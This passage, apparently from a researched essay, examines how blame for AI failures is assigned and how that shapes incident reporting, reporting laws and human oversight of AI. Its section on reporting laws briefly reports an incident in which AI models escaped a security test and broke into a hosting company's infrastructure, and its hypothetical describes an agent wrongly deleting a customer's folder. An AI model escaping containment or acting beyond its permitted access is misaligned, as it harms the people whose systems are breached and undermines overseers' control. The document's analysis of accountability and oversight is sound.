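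The researchers tested three ways of having a model find the error in a log: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. Showing the whole log worked best for finding the agent, while going step by step was better for finding the step. An error can be hard to trace because every later step may be competent work on the wrong problem. If a planning agent misreads the question at step 3, for example, the failure may become visible only at step 40.

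Asking a model to reason counterfactually seems to help it find the step that went wrong. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model infer why a step failed, propose a corrected action and predict what would have followed. It found the right step in 47.5% of logs from automatically designed systems, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. For hand-designed systems, the rates were 29.3% and 12.1%. At these rates, a developer who trusted the answer would usually repair the wrong step, though newer models may well do better.

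The scores also depend on labels from people who read the logs instead of repeating the runs, and people make mistakes at this too. The definition itself doesn't work when a run contains two independent errors and either would have ruined it, as in the two-route version of the wholesaler's loss. Correcting one error still leaves the other, so no single step meets the definition.

An automatic guess about which step failed is more useful as a shortlist of steps to test with real reruns. Testing each step of a 100-step log 25 times would take 2,500 reruns, while testing five suspected steps would take 125. The shortlist helps only if it includes the faulty step. If two steps were at fault, the investigator would have to correct them together to find out.

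## How does blame affect which failures are reported?

Investigators can rerun a failure only if somebody reports it and keeps the log. The person who notices a failure could often get the blame for it. Suppose that, a month before the wholesaler lost its orders, the engineer who had removed the confirmation step saw the agent mistakenly delete another customer's folder, and nobody else noticed. A report would persuade the consultancy to restore the step, which would save its customers $200,000 in lost records. It would also give the engineer a one-in-five chance of losing the job, which would cost them $50,000. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $10,000, far less than the benefit, but the engineer bears all of that cost and gets almost none of the benefit.

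Users face the same choice, and a worker who wasn't supposed to use the AI can't report a failure without also admitting to using it. Companies face it on a larger scale. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and hide technical findings that could become evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but according to the paper, there is no reason to expect better with AI.

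### How "user error" hides failures

A reported failure can still drop out of the statistics if the report blames the user. This matters most when people count AI failures separately from users' mistakes. Whether the user is to blame can be disputed, as it was after the Kiro outage.

Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong folder 100 times in a year, and in 60 of those cases the user's request was vague. If the company records those 60 as user error, it will count only 40 AI failures. A confirmation step that would have prevented all 100 will then appear to prevent only 40, and managers may decide it isn't worth the annoyance. The users did make a mistake in all 60 cases, but the count is misleading because the company records only one cause for each failure, although each had more than one.

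The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would add a similar exclusion to the law on reporting. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The draft limits this to cases where people used the system as intended or misused it in a foreseeable way, and excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". Vague requests are easy to foresee, so many incidents caused by user error should still count. But the company that sells the system is the first to judge which errors were unexpected, and it has an incentive to classify them that way to avoid reporting the incident.

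The same draft mentions two broader definitions. EU rules on medical devices treat a user's error as an incident if the device's ergonomic design led to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Under the OECD's definition, all 100 deletions would count if they did enough damage.

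### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation regulators have tried for half a century to make reporting less risky for people who report. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by the pilots' association AOPA, explains that investigators of a 1974 airliner crash found that people in American aviation had not been sharing information about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry and can suspend a pilot's licence, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since 1976.

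A pilot who makes a mistake sends a report to NASA. Under FAA procedure, NASA analyses the report, removes details that could identify anyone, and publishes what it learns. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to take action against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported promptly.

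NASA lists several conditions for the waiver, including that the violation was inadvertent and that the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on any reports of them with the reporter's name attached.

The waiver gives pilots a personal benefit that offsets the downsides of reporting, and AOPA says pilots often file to get it. NASA gets the information even if their motive is selfish. The system shows that people will report their own mistakes on these terms, but it has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have reported without the waiver. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, because those who fear a penalty have the most reason to file.

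European aviation law relies on a principle called just culture, under which organisations don't punish staff for honest mistakes but still punish recklessness and deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, points out that the EU combines this principle with mandatory and voluntary reporting and a requirement to remove identifying details, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

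### Fear of blame in hospitals

Hospitals have found it harder to persuade staff that reporting is safe. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on the English health service, describes focus groups in mental health care in which many participants thought the main purpose of incident reports was to assign blame. Ambulance staff also described a history of fear and poor reporting, though they said both had improved. In a survey covered by *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Settings*, staff gave low scores both to how their hospital treated people who made errors and to how often colleagues reported errors. Fear of a reprimand is one likely reason for the low reporting, and patients' demands for compensation may be another.

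These are mostly staff opinions about why people keep quiet. Filed reports provide a different kind of evidence. *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (Cooper, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found blame directed at a person in 45% of 2,148 reports from family practices in England and Wales. The writer blamed somebody else in 36% of all the reports and accepted personal responsibility in 2%.

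The people who wrote the reports blamed others about 18 times as often as themselves. Part of that gap is reasonable, since a family doctor who receives a prescription with the wrong dose will naturally report the person who wrote it. But fear and self-serving bias would both widen the gap. If reports about AI follow the same pattern, users will tend to blame the system and developers will tend to blame the users. A count of the causes given in such reports would then partly reflect who wrote them.

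Just culture policies may increase reporting, but this is less certain than their supporters suggest. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* cites research linking a restorative version, which focuses on repairing harm and supporting the people involved, with more reporting and lower mortality. However, well-run hospitals may be more likely to adopt such policies and to have fewer deaths anyway. An increase in reports could also mean more errors rather than more candour. A better test would be to search patients' records for errors and compare the share that staff had reported before and after the policy, in hospitals that adopted it and in similar ones that did not.

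A no-blame policy may also fail to change how colleagues behave. In *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, staff comments generally supported a no-blame culture, but some said that colleagues blamed each other and gossiped. Whether people blamed a person or the process depended partly on whether the error had led to an incident or a near miss, and whether the person seemed lazy. Some staff also complained that nobody told them what happened after a report was filed. That would discourage reporting even if nobody feared blame, because staff wouldn't see what reporting achieved.

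Staff may also have good reason to distrust the investigators. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that healthcare investigations focus too much on individual culpability and often recommend changing people's behaviour instead of the system.

### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices offer some direct evidence about AI, because manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, classified 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. They attributed 93% to a problem with the device and 7% to how someone used it. The use problems were about four times as likely as the device problems to have harmed someone.

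Misusing a device may be more dangerous than a typical malfunction, or people may report their own misuse only when it hurts a patient and they can't easily hide it. In the second case, many harmless mistakes would be missing from the database, and misuse would be more common and less dangerous than it appears.

The FDA's labels don't establish who was at fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes 275 reports about a blood glucose monitor. Of these, 231 were labeled "malfunction", but many of those attributed the problem to the user. One person had used an expired test strip, and another report's conclusion was "misuse of the device". Counting the labels would therefore exaggerate the device's faults, but the written explanations may exaggerate the users' faults, especially if the manufacturer wrote them. An investigator would want to know, for instance,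 whether the monitor could have warned the user about the expired strip.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), which involved only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 had no reported events. They may be safer or less widely used, or their failures may have gone unreported. Only 30 of the 691 devices had a published warning that user error was a potential risk. A manufacturer that blames the user after a failure should have to explain whether it foresaw the mistake and what it did to prevent it.

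### Where public records put the configurer

Databases of AI incidents also categorize who was involved, which affects what researchers can learn about blame. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, lists the alleged developer and alleged deployer of each system. The word "alleged" is sensible because editors seldom have access to logs. The database includes the Kiro outage, although Amazon attributed it to user error. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), one of the database's sources, is a personal blog post that quotes Amazon's claim and argues against it.

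Researchers at MIT built a causal taxonomy that classifies AI risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether this was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends combining this taxonomy with a list of harms as a possible common standard for incident reports. The OECD also has a common reporting framework, and the European Commission wants to align its own rules with it.

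None of these schemes gives the consultancy in the wholesaler's case an obvious place.

| Scheme | Relevant categories | Where the consultancy would go |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged developer; alleged deployer | Neither, unless an editor stretches one of them |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human or AI | "Human", together with Dana and the wholesaler |
| OECD definition of an incident | Development, use or malfunction | Possibly development, possibly use |

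The MIT taxonomy's choice between human and AI fits this case particularly badly. A researcher could reasonably enter "AI" because the agent chose the folder, but the entry would then omit the decision to remove the confirmation step. Another researcher could enter "human" and omit the agent's mistake. Someone who later used these entries to find out whether models or their set-ups cause more failures would mostly be measuring how researchers choose between the two labels.

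*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests a better form, which would replace the question about "likely causality" with prompts to consider the data, the model, the system, the context of use and governance failures. Reporters would also mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. They could then list the missing confirmation step under "system" and still record the agent's choice of folder. A separate entry for whoever set the permissions would be even clearer.

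More detail makes it harder to protect the reporter, though. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to keep individual cases from standing out. If only one consultancy sets up a certain kind of agent, a precise description of the agent's permissions would identify the consultancy. The details that investigators most need may therefore have to stay in a confidential version of the report.

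### Who has to report?

Voluntary databases depend on incidents that somebody has already made public, so lawmakers have begun to require reports. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares these laws.

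*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the reporting duty seems not to cover any systems yet. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A separate reporting duty already covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

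California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power. Counsel Stack reproduces the bill's section on reporting.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider; deployers must alert the provider and the authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
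| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and California's start when the company discovers one. This gives companies some reason not to look hard for incidents.

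None of these laws would require anyone to report the loss of the furniture orders, because a server-maintenance agent isn't a high-risk system and the harm was far too small for California's law. Even a major incident may not have to be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

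OpenAI also disclosed the incident to European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

The forms also differ in how much information they collect about the cause. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it has no question about who configured the system. Under the EU's template for general-purpose models, developers report the chain of events and, eventually, a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. An investigator could find a bad system prompt from that analysis, but only if the developer looked for one.

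### Do these laws protect the reporter?

California protects some employees from retaliation for reporting AI developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may tell the authorities that a developer has broken the law, for example by failing to report a critical incident. Employees responsible for handling such incidents may also report catastrophic risks when nobody has broken a law. Contractors have no such protection, although AI companies often hire them to test for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the employee can also sue for damages.

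Article 73 of the AI Act has no clause that protects reporters, but another part of the Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it studied had suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation was a deterrent in more than 40% of cases. The sample is small and includes only people who eventually spoke up, and fear is presumably more common among those who never did.

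Whistleblower laws protect an employee who exposes somebody else's wrongdoing, while NASA's reporting system protects a pilot who admits a mistake. If the engineer at the consultancy reported removing the confirmation step, a whistleblower law might stop the employer from punishing them for the report, but it wouldn't excuse the removal.

Companies also get some reassurance about reporting. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm network act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, wonders whether this will hold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Regulators should ask such questions, but a company may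 choose not to report a borderline case to avoid them.

### The case against protection

Protecting people who report failures can make it harder to hold anyone to account. California will publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027, but as Johnson (2025) notes for the news site CalMatters, the public won't learn which models were involved. Customers will therefore have no way to avoid the worst ones. A company could also abuse immunity by reporting a dangerous setting, leaving it in place, and pointing to the report when somebody gets hurt.

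There is also a moral objection to medicine's no-blame culture, which *No Blame No Gain?* argues should be replaced with a "responsibility culture". It cites a review in which just under 10% of hospital admissions involved an adverse event, almost half of them avoidable. With that much avoidable harm, it is hard to tell patients that nobody did anything wrong. They may reasonably want someone to explain what happened and take responsibility for putting it right, and a hospital that blames every error on "the system" may do neither.

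Supporters of protecting people who report failures can reply that the protection needn't cover everything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting works better when reporters share an interest in reducing the risk, or when the reporting system offers safe harbours (promises not to punish people who report) or other incentives. In aviation, the promise excludes deliberate violations and crimes, and EU law combines a duty to report with lenient treatment of honest mistakes.

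This reply is persuasive for near misses but weaker for serious harm. NASA's system excludes accidents, whereas Article 73 and SB 53 mostly apply only after serious harm has occurred. The American experience therefore supports protecting an engineer who reports that an agent deleted an unneeded folder much more than it supports protecting someone whose agent has killed a patient. Protecting people who report near misses is also easier to justify morally, because no victim loses a claim.

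The engineer could keep the job after promptly reporting an honest mistake, while the consultancy still paid for any losses. But that liability would give the consultancy a reason to discourage the report. One compromise would be to bar the wholesaler from using the report in court but let it demand the agent's logs and settings. The consultancy would then lose less by letting the engineer report, and the wholesaler would still have the evidence it most needed.

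## How does the prospect of blame change the way people oversee AI?

Organisations often guard against AI failures by having a person approve or reject what the system proposes. If a mistake gets through, others may blame that person. The prospect of blame might make the overseer check the AI's work more carefully, or choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to approve an AI system's choice between two drugs. Only one suits the patient, and either would do the same amount of harm if it were the wrong one. The table gives invented figures for how much blame the pharmacist would get in each case.

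| Pharmacist's decision | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 0 | 2 |
| Override the AI | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a pharmacist would receive 2 units of blame for following a faulty AI, because most colleagues would have done the same, and 10 for overriding a correct one, because that looks reckless. If the pharmacist thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI has picked the wrong drug, overriding it is better for the patient. But the expected blame is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for following the AI and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overriding it, so a pharmacist who only wanted to avoid blame would hand over the drug that is probably wrong.

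More generally, let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *F* the blame for following it when it is wrong, and *O* the blame for overriding it when it is right. Overriding is safer for the pharmacist only if

*p* > *O* / (*F* + *O*)

With these figures, the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%. When the chance of an AI mistake is between 50% and 83%, overriding the AI is more likely to be right but carries more expected blame for the pharmacist. Caring about the patient narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it. If the pharmacist minded harming the patient as much as 10 points of blame, the threshold would fall to 62.5%. If both mistakes carried equal blame, it would be 50%. If people blamed the pharmacist more for wrongly trusting the AI than for wrongly overriding it, the threshold would fall below 50%, and the pharmacist would override the AI too often.

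### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Mock jurors seem to judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with an AI, at least in some circumstances. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

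Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give standard care were safer from liability than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, offered no similar protection.

The first result could mean only that jurors distrust unusual treatment, since a doctor who rejected the standard advice had also departed from normal practice. The second suggests that the AI's opinion mattered too. When the AI gave unusual advice, doctors who rejected it had followed normal practice and doctors who accepted it had followed the AI, and jurors did not clearly favor either group. Agreeing with the AI therefore seems to have helped a doctor about as much as giving standard care.

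Tobia and colleagues conclude that the threat of lawsuits is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and may even encourage them to use it. But the same threat also gives doctors a reason to follow standard advice when it looks wrong for a particular patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for now is "as a confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment". This may be sound legal advice, but AI cannot correct doctors' mistakes if they heed it only when it agrees with them.

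People can also be blamed for ignoring an AI's warning. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality such as a brain bleed. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist had either worked without AI, used an AI that also missed the abnormality, or used an AI that found it. Participants were most likely to side with the patient when the AI had found it. Bernstein warns that missing something the AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

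Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that only a third did if they knew the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of the scans it calls clear that show a bleed. Presumably a bleed that a fairly reliable AI missed seemed hard for anyone to spot. Participants also judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rate and the AI had found the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This is reasonable too, because dismissing a warning isn't obviously careless if half of the AI's warnings are false alarms.

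Even when jurors are told the AI's error rates, they see an unrepresentative set of its disagreements with radiologists. A patient may sue over a bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist dismissed, but nobody sues when the AI's warning really was a false alarm. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to accept the AI's warnings, even if that means sending many healthy people for further tests.

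A March 2026 follow-up in Nature Health suggests that jurors also consider how many times a radiologist read a scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist checks a CT scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and misses a brain bleed that the AI has flagged. Doctors then give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes permanent injury. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that about 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if they were told the scan had been read once, and 53% if it had been read twice.

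The radiologist missed the same bleed both times, so jurors apparently gave credit for the extra effort. Effort is a better basis for blame than the outcome alone, but a hospital could add a second reading that lasts a few seconds and get much of the legal protection with little of the benefit to patients.

These participants all judged the doctor after learning that a patient had been harmed, and none of the experiments observed doctors at work. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a response to Tobia and colleagues, argues that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice. It probably does, but the size of the effect depends on what doctors think a jury would do, which these experiments didn't measure.

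### Bail judges and tennis umpires

In two studies of real decisions, people changed their behaviour when an algorithm changed the consequences of their mistakes. Neither study measured blame directly, so its role is inferred in both.

Judges in Kentucky decide during a short phone call whether someone under arrest must post money to get out of jail. An algorithm already rated each defendant's risk of being rearrested or failing to appear in court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law left the ratings unchanged but recommended that judges not demand money from anyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation with a reason as brief as "flight risk".

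Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who did not have to post money rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had not looked at the risk ratings until the law required them to. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

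According to Albright, a judge's mistake is visible when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they jail a harmless person, because nobody can tell what that person would have done outside. A recommendation to release reduces the blame for the visible mistake, since the judge can point out that the state advised it. Ignoring advice can increase the blame. Albright cites a killing by someone released on low bail, after which a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

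The evidence that judges' decisions changed is convincing, but only anecdotes like this one support the explanation. Judges may instead have felt they ought to follow a recommendation that came from the legislature, or they may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. In the abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's website, Albright does not mention liability and writes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

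Judges who defer to an algorithm to protect themselves may also make better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. If the AI is usually right when the overseer disagrees with it, fear of blame for overriding it improves some decisions.

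In tennis, researchers can check who was right, although there the machine oversees the people. From 2006, players in many professional matches could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would then show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared the officials' original calls in 109 matches without such challenges and 589 matches with them.

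When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres out, officials in matches with challenges wrongly called it "in" 8.6 percentage points more often, up from about 25% before. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 points less often. Having a machine that could correct them changed which mistakes the officials made, but did not make them careless or less accurate overall. Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance.

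A wrong "out" call causes more trouble than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials made more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls, even though challenges corrected 34% of their mistaken "in" calls near the line and only 22% of their mistaken "out" calls. They therefore don't seem to have been trying only to avoid being overruled.

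Calls within a match followed a similar pattern. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, officials became more likely to call later close balls "in". After an overturned "in" call, they became more likely to call them "out", but the change was smaller.

Embarrassment may explain these changes, but Almog and colleagues could not separate it from other explanations, such as officials learning from their corrections. Tournaments also did not adopt challenges at random. When the researchers considered only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

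Concern about how they look to others can also make people use AI too little. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people disregarded an AI's recommendations for this reason, and another in which workers relied on AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they used it.

### Operators who lack control

The pharmacist could estimate how likely the AI was to be wrong and could choose the other drug. Many overseers can do neither. In Elish's main examples of moral crumple zones, the operators were short of information, time or authority.

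In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the critical tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that began the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

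The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information but little time to make sense of it. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the problem, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had begun replacing these sensors because of icing but had not yet reached this plane.

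News reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. But the driver, whose job was to watch the road, may have been watching a video. If so, she deserved some of the blame, though Elish reasonably questions whether a company should rely on someone staying alert for the rare moment when a car needs help.

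Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The New York Times attributed the accidents to a "Computer Mistake". Elish notes that investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault themselves.

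Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea and relied heavily on press coverage, so they can't show how often operators get too much blame. They also don't show how fear of blame affects operators beforehand. But Three Mile Island does show the limits of fear as a safeguard, because the operators would have had the wrong information about the water no matter how much they feared making a mistake.

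Laws that require human oversight can put many more people in this position. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found two problems. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as catching an algorithm's mistakes. Second, as a result, human review makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency that adopted it and the company that sold it blame the front-line staff who were supposed to catch its errors. Green's examples of the second problem include facial recognition in Detroit and an algorithm for Austria's job service.

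If Green is right, an agency has a reason to add a reviewer without giving them a realistic chance of succeeding. Suppose a benefits office assigns one person 240 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. The reviewer has two minutes for each, perhaps enough to read the recommendation but not the applicant's file, yet their name is on every decision. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes a similar point about staff who review automated bans on Gmail accounts, noting that they "are on a tight schedule".

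Green wants people to supervise algorithms. Before using one, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that staff can oversee it effectively. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This would put the burden on the organisation that chooses the system, but it would be slow, and people might approve a plan without reading the evidence. American lawmakers seem to prefer the simpler rule of requiring human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes such review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

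### Does accountability make people more careful?

The best argument for naming a responsible person is that people take more care when they have to answer for a decision. People can be careless with automated aids. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always accurate. Half of them also had a computer that told them when to respond. It was right about 94% of the time, and these students knew it could be wrong.

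The computer did not report six events that the instruments showed. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Even so, students with the computer did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 out of 100 events compared with 84 for the others, and they would have done better still if they had kept checking their instruments.

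In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias. Accountability can therefore improve oversight, at least when people have something reliable to check the machine against.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that holding professional pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so the experiment may have added little to their sense of accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment held them accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to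 feel accountable.

Later tests are small but mostly encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated the difference. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent, which suggests they were paying attention to it but doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

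Participants in these experiments risked, at worst, an awkward conversation with a researcher, so the results are better evidence for asking overseers to explain their decisions than for threatening them with dismissal or a lawsuit. A severe threat might make overseers even more careful, or it might lead to the defensive choices that the pharmacist's table predicts.

How people oversee AI depends partly on what they expect to be blamed for. If a hospital asks the pharmacist to justify following the AI as well as overriding it, the blame for following a faulty AI might rise from 2 to 10. The threshold would then return to 50%, and the safest choice for the pharmacist would also be the most accurate. But if the hospital demands reasons only for overrides, following the AI becomes even safer for the pharmacist. Kentucky's judges, for example, needed a reason only when they departed from the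 recommendation. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability can lead to worse decisions when people try to anticipate what a third party would prefer.

### What an overseer needs

Under the path model, it is fair to blame an overseer for an accident only if the overseer had an obligation to prevent it and could have done so. Putting someone's name on a decision gives them that obligation, but it doesn't make them any more able to prevent the accident.

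Suppose that, after the furniture wholesaler loses its orders, the hosting company hires a reviewer to approve every deletion its agent proposes. The reviewer needs enough time to open each folder before deciding, and needs to know what customers still use, why the agent chose the folder, and how often its proposals have been wrong. The reviewer must also be able to refuse a deletion or stop the agent without first asking a manager, even if the server then stays full overnight.

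If the company withholds any of these, much of the blame for the next lost folder belongs to whoever designed the job, but the reviewer may get it anyway. People who work with an AI tend to accept more responsibility than people who work with a colleague, and jurors who cannot hold an AI at fault sometimes shift the AI's share of the blame to the user. Training the reviewer to be more vigilant would address only part of the problem, because Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace over-reliance on automated systems to technical design and organisations as well as to users.

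A reviewer with the time, information and authority to do the job can fairly be held to account for doing it badly. For this to be useful, the company would have to examine more than the deletions that ended in disaster. Every month, it could take a random sample of approvals and refusals and ask someone who doesn't know how they turned out whether the reviewer had checked properly. Reviewers would then have to answer for approving everything unread, even if no customer had lost a file yet, but would have little to fear from a reasonable mistake made after opening the folder.

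## How does misplaced blame affect the feedback used to correct AI?

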